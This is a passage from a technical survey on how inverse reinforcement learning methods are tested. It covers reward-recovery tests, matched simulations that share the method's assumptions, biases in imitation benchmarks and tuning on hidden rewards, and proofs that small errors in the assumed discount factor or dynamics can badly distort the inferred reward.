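All these measures depend on which transitions the researcher samples. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze with a reward they called Mirage. It matches the known reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was below 0.0001 on transitions from an expert, who never goes near that spot, and 0.017 on transitions from random movement. It was large, at 0.397, only on transitions from a mixture of expert and random movement, which got around the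 wall and then wandered. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as badly as any they tested, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the known reward.

### Retraining in a changed environment

If a recovered reward is meant for use in new environments, researchers can test it in one. They infer the reward in one environment, change the environment, train a new agent on the inferred reward and score that agent with the known reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presents AIRL, a method designed to recover rewards that still work when the environment changes.

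AIRL trains an agent against a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a given step came from the demonstrator or from the agent. The agent earns reward for steps that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms take the form of potential shaping so that they absorb the part of f that reflects future prospects and leave g as the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the known reward up to a constant if the known reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic and satisfy a technical condition.

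They tested this in a maze where the agent had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Agents reached the goal consistently only when trained on an AIRL reward that depended on states alone. When the reward could also depend on actions, agents followed the old route into the wall. In a second test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A fresh agent trained on the AIRL reward scored 130.3 by turning round and crawling. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8, and an agent trained on the known reward scored 315.5. The inferred reward clearly carried over to the altered ant, but training on it produced less than half the score that training on the known reward did.

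Other researchers have had mixed results with these tests. *f-IRL* (2020) used the ant code from Fu and colleagues but could not match the performance they had reported for AIRL. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a variant failed to relearn running on an altered ant, and suggests that the original choice of leg lengths may have favoured AIRL. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses one training algorithm to recover the reward and another to train the new agent, and with this setup reports better transfer to changed mazes and ant bodies than rival methods achieved.

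Gleave and colleagues tested AIRL in the maze alongside two methods that learned from more direct information, one from reward labels and the other from comparisons between trajectories. The scores are totals of the known reward, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | Agent trained during inference | Fresh agent, same maze | Fresh agent, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
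| Known reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Reward labels | 0.04 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The agents that AIRL trained while it was inferring the reward did about as well as one trained on the known reward. New agents trained on the finished reward failed, even in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards were reasonable only on the steps the original agents took. A paper that reported only the original agents' scores would have shown near-perfect performance from a poor reward. Training a new agent from scratch on the inferred reward removes this problem, and training another on the known reward shows how well the learner could have done.

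### When the environment gives away the goal

The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. A run ends when it falls. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a Hopper agent trained with a common imitation method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), but with the discriminator left untrained. The discriminator gave every step a probability, D, of 0.5 of coming from the demonstrator, so every step earned the same reward of about 0.69 under the usual formula, −log(1 − D).

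The agent scored around 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. It had seen no demonstrations, and its reward did not measure hopping. But a positive reward at every step gave it an incentive to stay upright, which earns a lot of points on this task.

The same formula works badly when the demonstrator wants to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a demonstrator that goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An imitator could go back to the first state once before finishing. With γ = 0.99 and the resulting discriminator, the direct route earns about 1.78 and the detour about 2.44, so the learned reward favours the detour. When they used this formula for a robot arm that had to reach or push blocks, the agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. An alternative formula,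 log D, is always negative and has the opposite bias, towards ending the run early. Their method avoids both biases by learning a reward for the state after the run ends, which earlier methods had assumed to be zero.

Many Atari games have a similar problem, according to Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. A player who doesn't take the actions that lead to winning tends to get stuck or die. A curiosity-driven agent, rewarded only for finding new experiences and not for its score, therefore still tends to score well. Shah and colleagues argue that benchmarks with built-in rewards are often poor tests of learning from people, because the environment provides information about the goal. They chose Minecraft for their competition partly because a player in its open world could be pursuing many different goals.

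A simple control is to train the same agent on a constant reward, once positive and once negative, and report how far the inferred reward improves on the better of the two. On the Hopper, where the better constant reward scores about 1,000, a method that scores 1,200 has gained about 200 points from its demonstrations. It also helps to write two rewards for the same environment, such as one for hopping forward and one for hopping backward, and check that the method can tell their demonstrators apart, which a constant reward can't do.

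### When the recorded data are enough

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed record of behaviour and cannot try actions for itself. This is attractive for testing inferred rewards because it avoids the cost and risk of new trials. But offline algorithms usually keep the agent close to the recorded actions, since they cannot check what other actions would do. If the record comes from a competent demonstrator, staying close to it is already a good policy, so the inferred reward has little effect on the result.

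Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that trivial rewards produced good policies on many standard offline datasets. A high score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method inferred the right reward. Before testing any inverse method, researchers can check a dataset by running the offline algorithm with a zero, constant or random reward. Only datasets on which the known reward produces clearly better policies than these can distinguish good inferred rewards from bad ones. Datasets that mix good and bad behaviour, or behaviour aimed at several goals, are more likely to pass this check, because copying the average behaviour in them doesn't solve the task.

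### When researchers tune on the hidden reward

Every learning method has settings, such as the size of a network or how fast it learns. Researchers commonly try many combinations and keep the one whose agent scores highest on the known reward. They don't give that reward to the inverse method, but they do use it to choose the settings, which someone studying a real driver or cook couldn't do.

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters. They trained more than 10,000 agents in nine simulated environments, five with walking or running bodies and four with a robot hand, using three imitation algorithms and 100 combinations of settings for each. They then simulated a practitioner who tries 25 combinations, picks one by some criterion, and only afterwards learns how much known reward it earns.

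Their substitute criteria used only the demonstrations and the agent's behaviour. One compared the agent's actions with the demonstrator's in the same states. Another compared the states each visited, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the effort needed to move one cloud of points onto another. A third used a neural network to estimate how unfamiliar the agent's states were, and a fourth used the reward the imitation algorithm had learned.

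Comparing visited states worked best. When Hussenot and colleagues used it to choose both the algorithm and its settings, the selected agents earned about as much as the demonstrators on average in both groups of environments, so tuning without the hidden reward is often possible. The learned reward was a poor guide, usually worse than comparing actions. One reason is that an adversarial method keeps changing its reward during training, so totals from different runs aren't on the same scale.

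On the robot-hand tasks, however, all three algorithms looked much better when researchers chose their settings using the known reward than when they used any substitute. Hussenot and colleagues warn that the usual practice of using the known reward can significantly overestimate an algorithm's performance. In some cases the selected agents beat the demonstrators they were meant to copy, which the researchers attribute to the selection process.

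Settings chosen on one task did not always work well on another. On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the demonstrator scores 100%, the adversarial algorithm scored 6% on a simulated humanoid with the settings that worked best on the Hopper, and 110% with settings chosen on the humanoid. Tuning on separate tasks with known rewards is legitimate, but choosing settings by comparing visited states on the target task worked better on average.

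In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah, the lead organiser of the BASALT competition, gave the same warning about learning from human feedback and compared it with research on language models. Researchers had overestimated how well those models learn from a few examples because they tuned the prompts on many. BASALT has no built-in reward to tune on, so this mistake is much harder to make there.

The choice of data can also give the method information about the hidden reward. On Frozen Lake, even the optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of runs, because the ice is slippery. The inverse learning error that Snoswell and colleagues measured stayed above zero until they removed the failed runs. They disclose this filtering, and the result helps explain the error on the full data. But deciding which runs succeeded requires knowing the goal, which the method was supposed to infer.

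The control is to choose the settings and data by criteria that don't involve the known reward, and to use that reward only once, to compute the final score.

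## What does a passed test establish, and when is it circular?

Suppose a method passes a recovery test that avoids every problem described so far, and researchers then apply it to recordings of real drivers. How much should the pass raise their confidence in what they find?

### What a pass and a failure prove

Cognitive scientists face the same question when they fit models of learning and choice to people's behaviour in experiments. The quantities they estimate, such as how quickly a person learns from feedback, can't be observed directly, and neither can a reward. Before fitting a model to real people's data, they often do a parameter recovery analysis, in which they simulate participants with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices and compare the estimates with the true values.

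Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give an example with two slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The simulated participant plays 1,000 times, keeps an estimated value Q for each machine and updates it after every play:

Q ← Q + α · (r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the machine paid out and 0 if it didn't, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The participant picks machines by the Boltzmann rule with constant β. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 such participants with different values of α and β, and the fitted values agreed fairly well with the true ones. The estimates of β were best when β was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of α got worse too.

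This result shows that the code works and that 1,000 choices are enough to estimate two parameters. It also shows that the estimator recovers the right values if people learn and choose exactly as the model assumes, at least for the range of parameters in the simulation. A reward recovery test supports the same kinds of conclusions about an inverse method.

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because a method that can't recover a reward from a simulated demonstrator is unlikely to do better with a person. The simulated demonstrator follows the method's assumptions exactly, produces as much data as the researcher wants and never misunderstands the task. Wilson and Collins say poor recovery points to a bug in the code, which they consider fairly likely from their own experience, or to an experiment too small for the model.

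However, a real person who makes more mistakes may be easier to study than a simulated demonstrator with a very high β, which makes too few to reveal much about its reward. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating the range of parameters found by fitting real data, and they say failures outside that range aren't necessarily a problem.

These tests are most informative when researchers publish the failures. econirl's *Simulation Studies* covers seven simulated problems and includes crashes and timeouts in its tables. Most methods match the demonstrators' choice probabilities on easy problems, but many do not on harder ones.

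Passing a recovery test doesn't rule out other explanations of the behaviour. Wilson and Collins simulated five models of a slot-machine player and fitted all five to each set of choices. In the simplest model, the player chooses at random, perhaps favouring one machine. The fitting procedure selected the correct model for this player 100% of the time. But in the noisier of their two simulations, it also selected the random model for about a fifth of the other players. If all five models are equally likely beforehand, a player assigned to the random model has only a 54% chance of having chosen at random. An ordinary recovery test simulates only demonstrators that fit the method's own model, so it can't produce a figure like the 54%, which also depends on the results for other kinds of player.

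Wilson and Collins call successful recovery "a best-case scenario", because the process that generates human behaviour is probably more complex than any model. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* (2025) similarly describes parameter recovery as a test under ideal conditions. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that high correlations between true and estimated parameters for 200 simulated agents justify using the model on empirical data. That is reasonable if it means that the estimates would be worthless without good recovery, but the correlations are not evidence that the human participants think the way the model describes.

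### Checking a method on many known answers

Bayesian inverse methods start with a prior, the probability of each possible reward before seeing the behaviour, and return a posterior, the probabilities after seeing it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* that testing such methods against a single known answer can be misleading.

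In a version of their example, an unknown number has a prior centred on 0 with a variance of 1, and measuring it adds noise that also has a variance of 1. The true value is 0, but the measurement is 2.1. Correct code gives a posterior centred on 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the truth is about 1.5 standard deviations from the centre. Code that wrongly sets both variances to 10 gives the same centre but a standard deviation of 2.24, so the truth is less than half a standard deviation away and the faulty code seems to do better on this run.

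Talts and colleagues propose simulation-based calibration instead. The researcher draws a true value from the prior, simulates data using that value, runs the method, takes several samples from the posterior, and counts how many fall below the true value. With nine samples the count can be anything from 0 to 9, and over many repetitions a correct method gives each count equally often. The posteriors are too wide if the counts cluster in the middle and too narrow if they cluster at both ends.

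*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes this procedure and the test with a single known answer as two ends of a spectrum, and notes that the fuller check takes much more computing because it fits the model many times. Many IRL tests are close to the single-answer end, such as the econirl gridworld, which has three fixed weights. Testing many different rewards would show whether a method works in general or only suits one of them.

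Talts and colleagues write that their procedure checks only the computation, so even a perfect result can't guarantee that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) agree that the procedure can't detect a difference between the model and the process that generated the real data. They recommend combining it with checks that compare the model's predictions with real observations.

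A method could pass earlier versions of the check while ignoring the data. Suppose half of all simulated diners prefer soup and half prefer pasta. A method that gives each preference a probability of 50%, whatever the diner orders, is perfectly calibrated because its probabilities match the proportions, but it has learned nothing about any individual diner. Modrák and colleagues show that the check can detect this if it also compares quantities that depend on the data, such as how probable the observed orders are under each candidate preference.

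### Where the circularity lies

Let f stand for the behaviour model with all its settings, so that f(R) is the behaviour it produces from a reward R. The inverse method looks for a reward that f would turn into the observed behaviour, a step we can write as f⁻¹. In a matched test, the simulator uses the same behaviour model and settings as the inverse method, so a pass means that

f⁻¹(f(R)) = R

apart from estimation error and differences between equivalent rewards. Whether this is true depends only on f and the algorithm that inverts it. It could be true even if no person had ever behaved as f describes.

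A real person turns a reward into behaviour by some unknown process h, and the method then returns

f⁻¹(h(R))

The reward inferred from a person's behaviour is their real reward, or one equivalent to it, only if f, the algorithm's model of how a reward leads to behaviour, would have produced the same behaviour from the real reward. A difference between f and h, the way the person's reward actually leads to behaviour, is called misspecification. A matched test can't detect it because the simulated demonstrator also follows f, so h plays no part in the test. In the same way, someone who draws a 10-centimetre line with a misprinted ruler and measures it with the same ruler will get 10 centimetres.

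A matched test, in which the simulated demonstrators follow the behaviour model that the algorithm assumes, is a legitimate check of the algorithm. It becomes circular when researchers use it as evidence that people follow that model, because the demonstrators were programmed to follow it.

The behaviour model is only one of the assumptions that the simulator and the method usually share:

| Shared assumption | In a matched test | How a person might differ |
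|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | Both use, say, the Boltzmann rule | Acts from habit or copies other people |
| Noise level | Both use the same β | Is careful with some choices and careless with others |
| Discount factor | Both use the same γ | Is more impatient than the method assumes |
| Dynamics | The method gets the transition probabilities that the demonstrator planned with | Has mistaken beliefs about what an action will do |
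| Features | The reward depends on quantities that the method can observe | Cares about something that nobody recorded |
| Reward class | The reward has the form that the method searches for, such as a weighted sum | Has preferences that don't fit that form |

### A perfect fit to the wrong reward

An example shows what can go wrong when just one of these assumptions is false. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 4 after three steps. The method is given the immediate reward's value and infers the later reward's value, x, assuming that β = 1 and γ = 0.9.

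If the demonstrator's discount factor is also 0.9, the later reward is worth 4 × 0.9³ = 2.92 at the time of choice. This is 1.92 more than the immediate reward, so the demonstrator chooses to wait 87% of the time. The method solves

0.9³ · x − 1 = log(0.87 / 0.13)

and, apart from rounding, gets x = 4. The test is a success.

Now suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.5. The later reward is worth only 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 at the time of choice, and the demonstrator waits 38% of the time. The method still uses 0.9, so it accounts for the impatience by lowering its estimate of the later reward to x = 0.69. This estimate ranks the later reward below the immediate one, although the demonstrator values it four times as much.

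Nothing in the choices would reveal the mistake. A demonstrator with a reward of 0.69 and a discount factor of 0.9 would also wait 38% of the time, so the fit is perfect. The method would also predict new choices between the same two options correctly. More data would only make the wrong answer look more certain: after 10,000 choices, the 95% confidence interval for x would run from about 0.63 to 0.74. The error matters once someone acts on the result. An assistant that can hand over either reward immediately would choose the one worth 1 and withhold the one worth 4. (Varying the delay between the options would expose the error.)

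Other false assumptions also lead to wrong rewards. If the demonstrator's discount factor really is 0.9 but its β is 0.5 instead of 1, it waits 72% of the time and the method returns a reward of 2.69 instead of the true 4. A habit can also look like impatience. A demonstrator with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and the same true reward would wait 38% of the time if it had a bias of about 2.4 points towards the "now" button.

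Wilson and Collins simulated slot-machine players with a similar habit, a bias towards one side, then fitted the learning model with and without a term for the bias. Without that term, the estimates of both the learning rate and β were much less accurate, even though the rest of the model was correct. This is a mismatched test, in which the simulator is designed to break an assumption of the inverse method. One problem in econirl's suite allows a similar comparison. Its simulated viewers belong to different hidden types, and a method that assumes they are all alike fits one type but not the other.

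### The inverse crime

Researchers who reconstruct objects from indirect measurements, such as a body's shape from the way it scatters sound, call this problem an "inverse crime". In a textbook on scattering, David Colton and Rainer Kress used the term for using the same model both to generate artificial data and to reconstruct the object from them. They wanted the program that generates the data to have "no connection to the inverse solver" (quoted in Wirgin, 2004, *The inverse crime*).

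Wirgin partly defends the practice. In one of the paper's examples, a wave bounces off a flat mirror, and the task is to find the mirror's position from the reflected wave. Even with the correct model, there are infinitely many solutions, because moving the mirror by half a wavelength leaves the measurement unchanged. The matched calculation shows that one measurement isn't enough. It also suggests repeating the measurement at a different frequency, since only the true position fits both. Cao and colleagues used a matched test in the same way in their numerical example, where a second discount factor resolved the ambiguity left by the first.

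Wirgin also calculates what can happen when the models differ. Suppose the data depend on an unknown p as a₁p + a₂p², but the researcher inverts them with the simpler model a₁p. The estimate is then

p + (a₂/a₁) · p²

With p = 0.8 and a₂/a₁ = 0.5, it is 1.12, which is 40% too high. The correct quadratic model usually has two solutions, one of them right, while the simplified model gives a single wrong answer, so a unique answer is not evidence that the model is correct.

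Wirgin concludes that anyone who wants an accurate reconstruction should not choose an inversion model unconnected to the one that generated the data. That is good advice when the true model is known. Because the true model of human behaviour isn't known, a researcher needs to find out how large the error is under plausible alternatives.

Imaging researchers currently use matched tests but don't rely on them alone. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods that map the inside of a body from electrical measurements, calls the matched test a natural first step. For further simulated tests, it recommends generating the data on a different mesh, the grid of small cells on which the computer solves the equations. *AdjointFlow* (2026) describes a similar precaution for one task, in which the training data came from a highly accurate numerical solver and the test data came from two less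 accurate ones.

Changing the mesh in a physics simulation affects how the computer approximates the physics, but not the physics itself. That may be enough when the equations are well established and numerical error is the main concern, but no equations for human choice are as well established. Chen and colleagues trained a demonstrator with soft actor-critic and then inverted its behaviour with a different algorithm. This is closer to changing the mesh than to changing the physics, because both are maximum-entropy algorithms.

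### How much shared processing can flatter a method

In medical imaging, researchers have measured how optimistic such tests can be. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, which a computer turns into an image. To shorten scans, engineers develop algorithms that reconstruct the image from part of the data. They usually test an algorithm by taking a complete set of data, discarding most of it and comparing the reconstruction with the original image.

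Raw scanner data are scarce, so many researchers download finished images and convert them back into frequencies. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can make the task easier without anyone noticing. Many scanners enlarge an image by adding a border of zeros around the frequency data, often doubling its width and height. This leaves the real measurements in the centre, where the usual test procedure samples most densely. In one calculation, a nominal sampling rate of 17% became an effective rate of 24% or 38%, depending on how strongly the procedure favoured the centre.

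Shimron and colleagues took raw knee scans, processed them in this way and tested three kinds of algorithm. The measured error was 26% to 42% lower than on the unprocessed data. Heavy JPEG compression, another common processing step, lowered the measured error by 15% to 67%. They tuned and trained every algorithm separately for each version of the data, so poor tuning on the unprocessed scans doesn't explain the difference.

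The compressed images looked worse while their scores improved. This was possible because the reference image had gone through the same compression, so the lost detail did not count as an error. The same thing can happen in IRL if a researcher writes the known reward using only the features available to the method. Anything else a person might care about is then missing from both the demonstrations and the known reward, so omitting it does not lower the score.

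The improvement disappeared on realistic data. When Shimron and colleagues trained a neural network on the enlarged scans and tested it on scans without the added zeros, its performance fell by 47%.

Flattering data can change which method appears better, even if every method benefits from them. In Shimron and colleagues' results with half of the frequency data, the neural network had a lower error than compressed sensing, an older mathematical technique, on uncompressed scans (0.0064 compared with 0.0091), but a higher error on heavily compressed scans (0.0036 compared with 0.0030). Researchers sometimes reply that such data are still good enough for comparing methods because every method benefits, and Shimron and colleagues accept this in some cases.

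### Choosing a method by simulation

Economists have many ways to estimate the effect of a training programme on earnings, and some have suggested choosing between them by simulating data that resemble the real data. *Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński, 2018) checked whether this leads to the right choice.

They used a US work experience programme from the 1970s that had assigned people at random, so a simple comparison of averages gave a trustworthy estimate of its effect, $1,794. They combined the 185 participants with 7,660 people from a national survey and drew 1,000 samples from this population. They applied seven estimation methods to each sample to measure how well each method actually performed. They then built simulators from each sample and recorded which method performed best in the simulations.

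One type of simulator gave an imaginary programme to people who had not taken part, so that the true effect was zero. The other fitted statistical distributions to the data and drew artificial people from them. Advani and colleagues compared both with choosing a method at random and with the bootstrap, which resamples the real data:

| Way of choosing a method | Excess bias over the best method | Excess mean squared error over the best method |
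|---|---|---|
| Imaginary programme | 3,067% | 18% |
| Fitted distributions | 3,766% | 16% |
| Bootstrap | 1,000% | 8% |
| Random choice | 1,184% | 142% |

Bias is the average error over many samples, while mean squared error also includes random variation between samples. The percentages for bias are so large partly because the best method had a bias of only about $16. But the simulators also did worse than random choice in a second version of the test, where the smallest bias was $954. In a third version, which guaranteed that the methods' central assumption was true, they were again slightly worse than random choice on bias.

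A simpler example shows how a simulator can mislead. Advani and colleagues created data in which participants' earnings varied more than non-participants', which made one of two methods better. Choosing between the methods with either of two simulators that left out this difference gave the right answer only 1.9% and 3.0% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When the original data also lacked this difference, the same simulators gave the right answer 97.6% and 100% of the time.

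None of these methods infers rewards, so the figures don't apply to IRL, but the explanation probably does. The simulators reproduced random variation fairly well and errors due to missing features badly. A researcher can therefore reasonably use a matched test to estimate how many demonstrations to collect. Using one to choose between a method that assumes optimal behaviour and one that assumes Boltzmann noise is riskier, because the choice of simulator may determine which method scores better.

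### A recent test of learning people's values

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning how much importance an agent gives to different values, such as efficiency and sustainability. The method is meant to help software act on behalf of people whose priorities differ. Both of its stages closely match the simulations used to test it.

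In the first stage, the method learns what each value means in practice. It receives pairs of trajectories with a label y for how much better one of them serves the value. If A(τ) is the true total for trajectory τ, the label is

y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′)))

The method puts its learned totals into the same formula to get a prediction p, and training brings p as close to y as possible. When p equals y, the learned totals differ by the same amount as the true ones. For example, two routes with true efficiency totals of −1.8 and −2.1 get a label of 0.574, and log(0.574/0.426) gives back the difference of 0.3. Because the labels contain no noise, each one gives the method an exact difference in the true reward it is supposed to recover.

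Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that the learned totals must match the true ones up to a constant if the network can represent the true reward, training finds the best solution, and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories. The experiment can still test whether training works in practice and whether the result extends to new trajectories, which it largely did, but not whether people's judgements follow the formula.

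Real people don't give labels like 0.574, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate trajectories on a scale and putting the ratings into the formula. The labels then depend on how people use the scale. Ratings of 4 and 2 give a label of 0.88, while 8 and 4 give 0.98. If raters spread their scores more widely for comfort than for efficiency, the method will exaggerate differences in comfort, which can distort the importance it later assigns to the two values.

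In the second stage, the method uses maximum-entropy IRL to infer the weight an agent gives each value. In one simulation, firefighters balance professionalism against saving as many lives as possible. The researchers generated the firefighters' behaviour with soft value iteration, the planning procedure that the inverse algorithm also uses. They also gave the algorithm each agent's exact policy instead of sampled demonstrations, so the test didn't establish how much behaviour the method would need to observe. The algorithm recovered the weights to three decimal places when it used the true meanings of the two values, and the weights were off by at most about 0.002 when it used the learned meanings.

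The other simulation uses a road network based on part of Shanghai, with 714 road segments. Drivers take the best route according to their weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced their routes perfectly but did not always recover the weights. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together, so different weights can lead to the same routes. The matched test revealed that the data had more than one explanation, which is what Wirgin values such tests for.

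The abstract describes a method for learning from "observations and human demonstrations", but all the demonstrators in the experiments are simulated, as the paper later states. It assumes that rational agents can reproduce people's value-based decisions and leaves testing that assumption to future work. Its conclusions say that it is unclear how far the results extend to real-world data. The team had tested a related method on real data, but only for single decisions, not sequences of actions.

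Some researchers expect suitable data for inverse reinforcement learning to be relatively easy to obtain by observing the optimal behaviour of agents guided by their values. With people, however, nobody knows in advance which behaviour is optimal or which values guided it. The method could interpret a driver who takes a fast road out of habit as someone who cares about efficiency.

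## How far off can the inferred reward be when the assumed model is wrong?

In the discounting example, the method assumed a discount factor of 0.9 when the demonstrator's was 0.5, and it undervalued the later reward almost sixfold. That is a large error in the assumed model. Whether small errors do much harm is also important, because nobody has an exact model of how people act on what they want.

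### What counts as robust

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write f for the behaviour model that the method assumes and g for the one that the demonstrator really follows. If the true reward is R₂, then with unlimited data the method returns some reward R₁ for which

f(R₁) = g(R₂)

The assumed model f is robust to g if, for every R₂, any R₁ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R₂. The definition also requires that f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct, that f can explain any behaviour g produces, and that f and g differ. The last requirement excludes matched tests.

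Skalse and Abate treat two rewards as equivalent under a weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and under a stricter one if they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards meet the stricter standard exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

This gives a simple test for harmless errors. Suppose that assuming f recovers an equivalent reward when the demonstrator does follow f. Then f is robust to g exactly when a demonstrator following g always behaves like one following f with an equivalent reward. A wrong β, for instance, has the same effect as rescaling the reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. In the earlier two-option example, a wrong β led the method to return 2.69 instead of 4, but waiting was still the better choice.

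| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong temperature ε |

A method that assumes the demonstrator is optimal treats the observed actions as the set of best actions. If the demonstrator follows any other rule, the observed set will differ from the set of best actions for some rewards, and the method will then infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

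The Boltzmann-rational model does better because it only needs the best action to be the most frequent. Suppose a diner orders soup 90% of the time and otherwise picks salad or pasta at random, 5% each. A Boltzmann method correctly infers that soup is best, but it also infers that salad and pasta are equally good. If the diner actually values salad at 2 and pasta at 0, the method fails the stricter standard.

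Assuming either noisy model when the demonstrator follows the other can also produce the wrong reward. Suppose one road leads to a town with a single restaurant worth 1, and another to a town with ten restaurants worth 0.9 each. Ignoring discounting, a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with ε = 0.1 takes the second road 79% of the time, because it earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. A method that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator would infer that the second road is better, even though the first leads to the best restaurant.

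### Small errors in the discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even by the weaker standard. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward, but their definition covered only whether two rewards were equivalent, not how far apart they were.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced equivalence with a STARC distance, here halved so that it runs from 0 for rewards that rank all policies in the same order to 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. They proved that if potential shaping doesn't affect a behaviour model, which is true of all three standard ones, then any error in the discount factor, however small, removes every guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from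 the true one. A guarantee of 0.5 would be almost useless, since two rewards picked at random are almost always about that far apart. The theorem applies to every environment except those in which actions don't affect what happens next.

The proof uses rewards that offset each other over time. Suppose a person can finish at once for a reward of 1 or take a route with two steps, and compare two possible rewards for that route:

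| Reward on the two steps | Value of the route at γ = 0.90 | Value of the route at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 2 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 900, then −998 | 1.80 | −8.18 |

If the person's discount factor is 0.90, both rewards make the route worth 0.8 more than finishing at once, so a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the route 69% of the time under either reward. A method that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 gets the same data in both cases, so it must infer the same reward, one that favours the route at 0.91. That reward is right for the first person, but it reverses the ranking of the two options for the second, whose reward favours finishing at once by 9.18 at 0.91.

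The general proof has the same form. In the longer version of their work, Skalse and Abate show that for any two discount factors, however close, some pairs of rewards produce identical behaviour under one and rank policies in nearly opposite orders under the other. An inferred reward can't be near both rewards in such a pair. If they are a distance of 1 apart, it is at least 0.5 from one of them. Judging the result at the person's own discount factor of 0.90 would not help, because the rewards that fit the behaviour at 0.91 disagree with each other at 0.90 in the same way.

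A reward of 900 followed by −998 resembles a loan with interest. Large gains and losses that nearly cancel are common when people borrow, invest or train for something. For the more ordinary reward of 0 followed by 2, raising the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.91 changes the value of the route by only 0.02. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every reward, but it doesn't show how often the bad cases occur.

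Errors in practice may also be much larger than 0.01. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary fairly widely.

### Small errors in the dynamics

The result for dynamics works the same way, with redistribution over next states instead of shaping. Two rewards with the same average under the person's odds, like the earlier pairs (1, 1) and (100, −98), produce identical behaviour but have different averages under the odds the method assumes.

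Skalse and Abate give a more natural example on a board whose edges wrap around. The board is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. The method wrongly assumes that the agent always moves where it intends. Two different rewards can produce the same behaviour on this board. The first gives 1 for any move with a rightward component and −1 for any with a leftward component. The second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. Without slipping, an agent would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

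Assuming that rewards depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution on its own, but a shaped reward then includes the average potential of the next state, which depends on the transition probabilities. If the potential is large enough, a small error in those probabilities can still reverse the ranking.

Stronger restrictions on the reward can help. If exactly one transition in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so assuming the wrong one does no harm by the weaker standard. But the researcher has to know that the person's reward has this form.

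### Small errors in the behaviour itself

Skalse and Abate prove a third negative result, which doesn't involve any parameter. If the assumed model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, then bounding the difference between the true behaviour and the model's predictions can't guarantee a STARC distance below 1, however small the bound is. Both noisy models are continuous, so the result applies to them.

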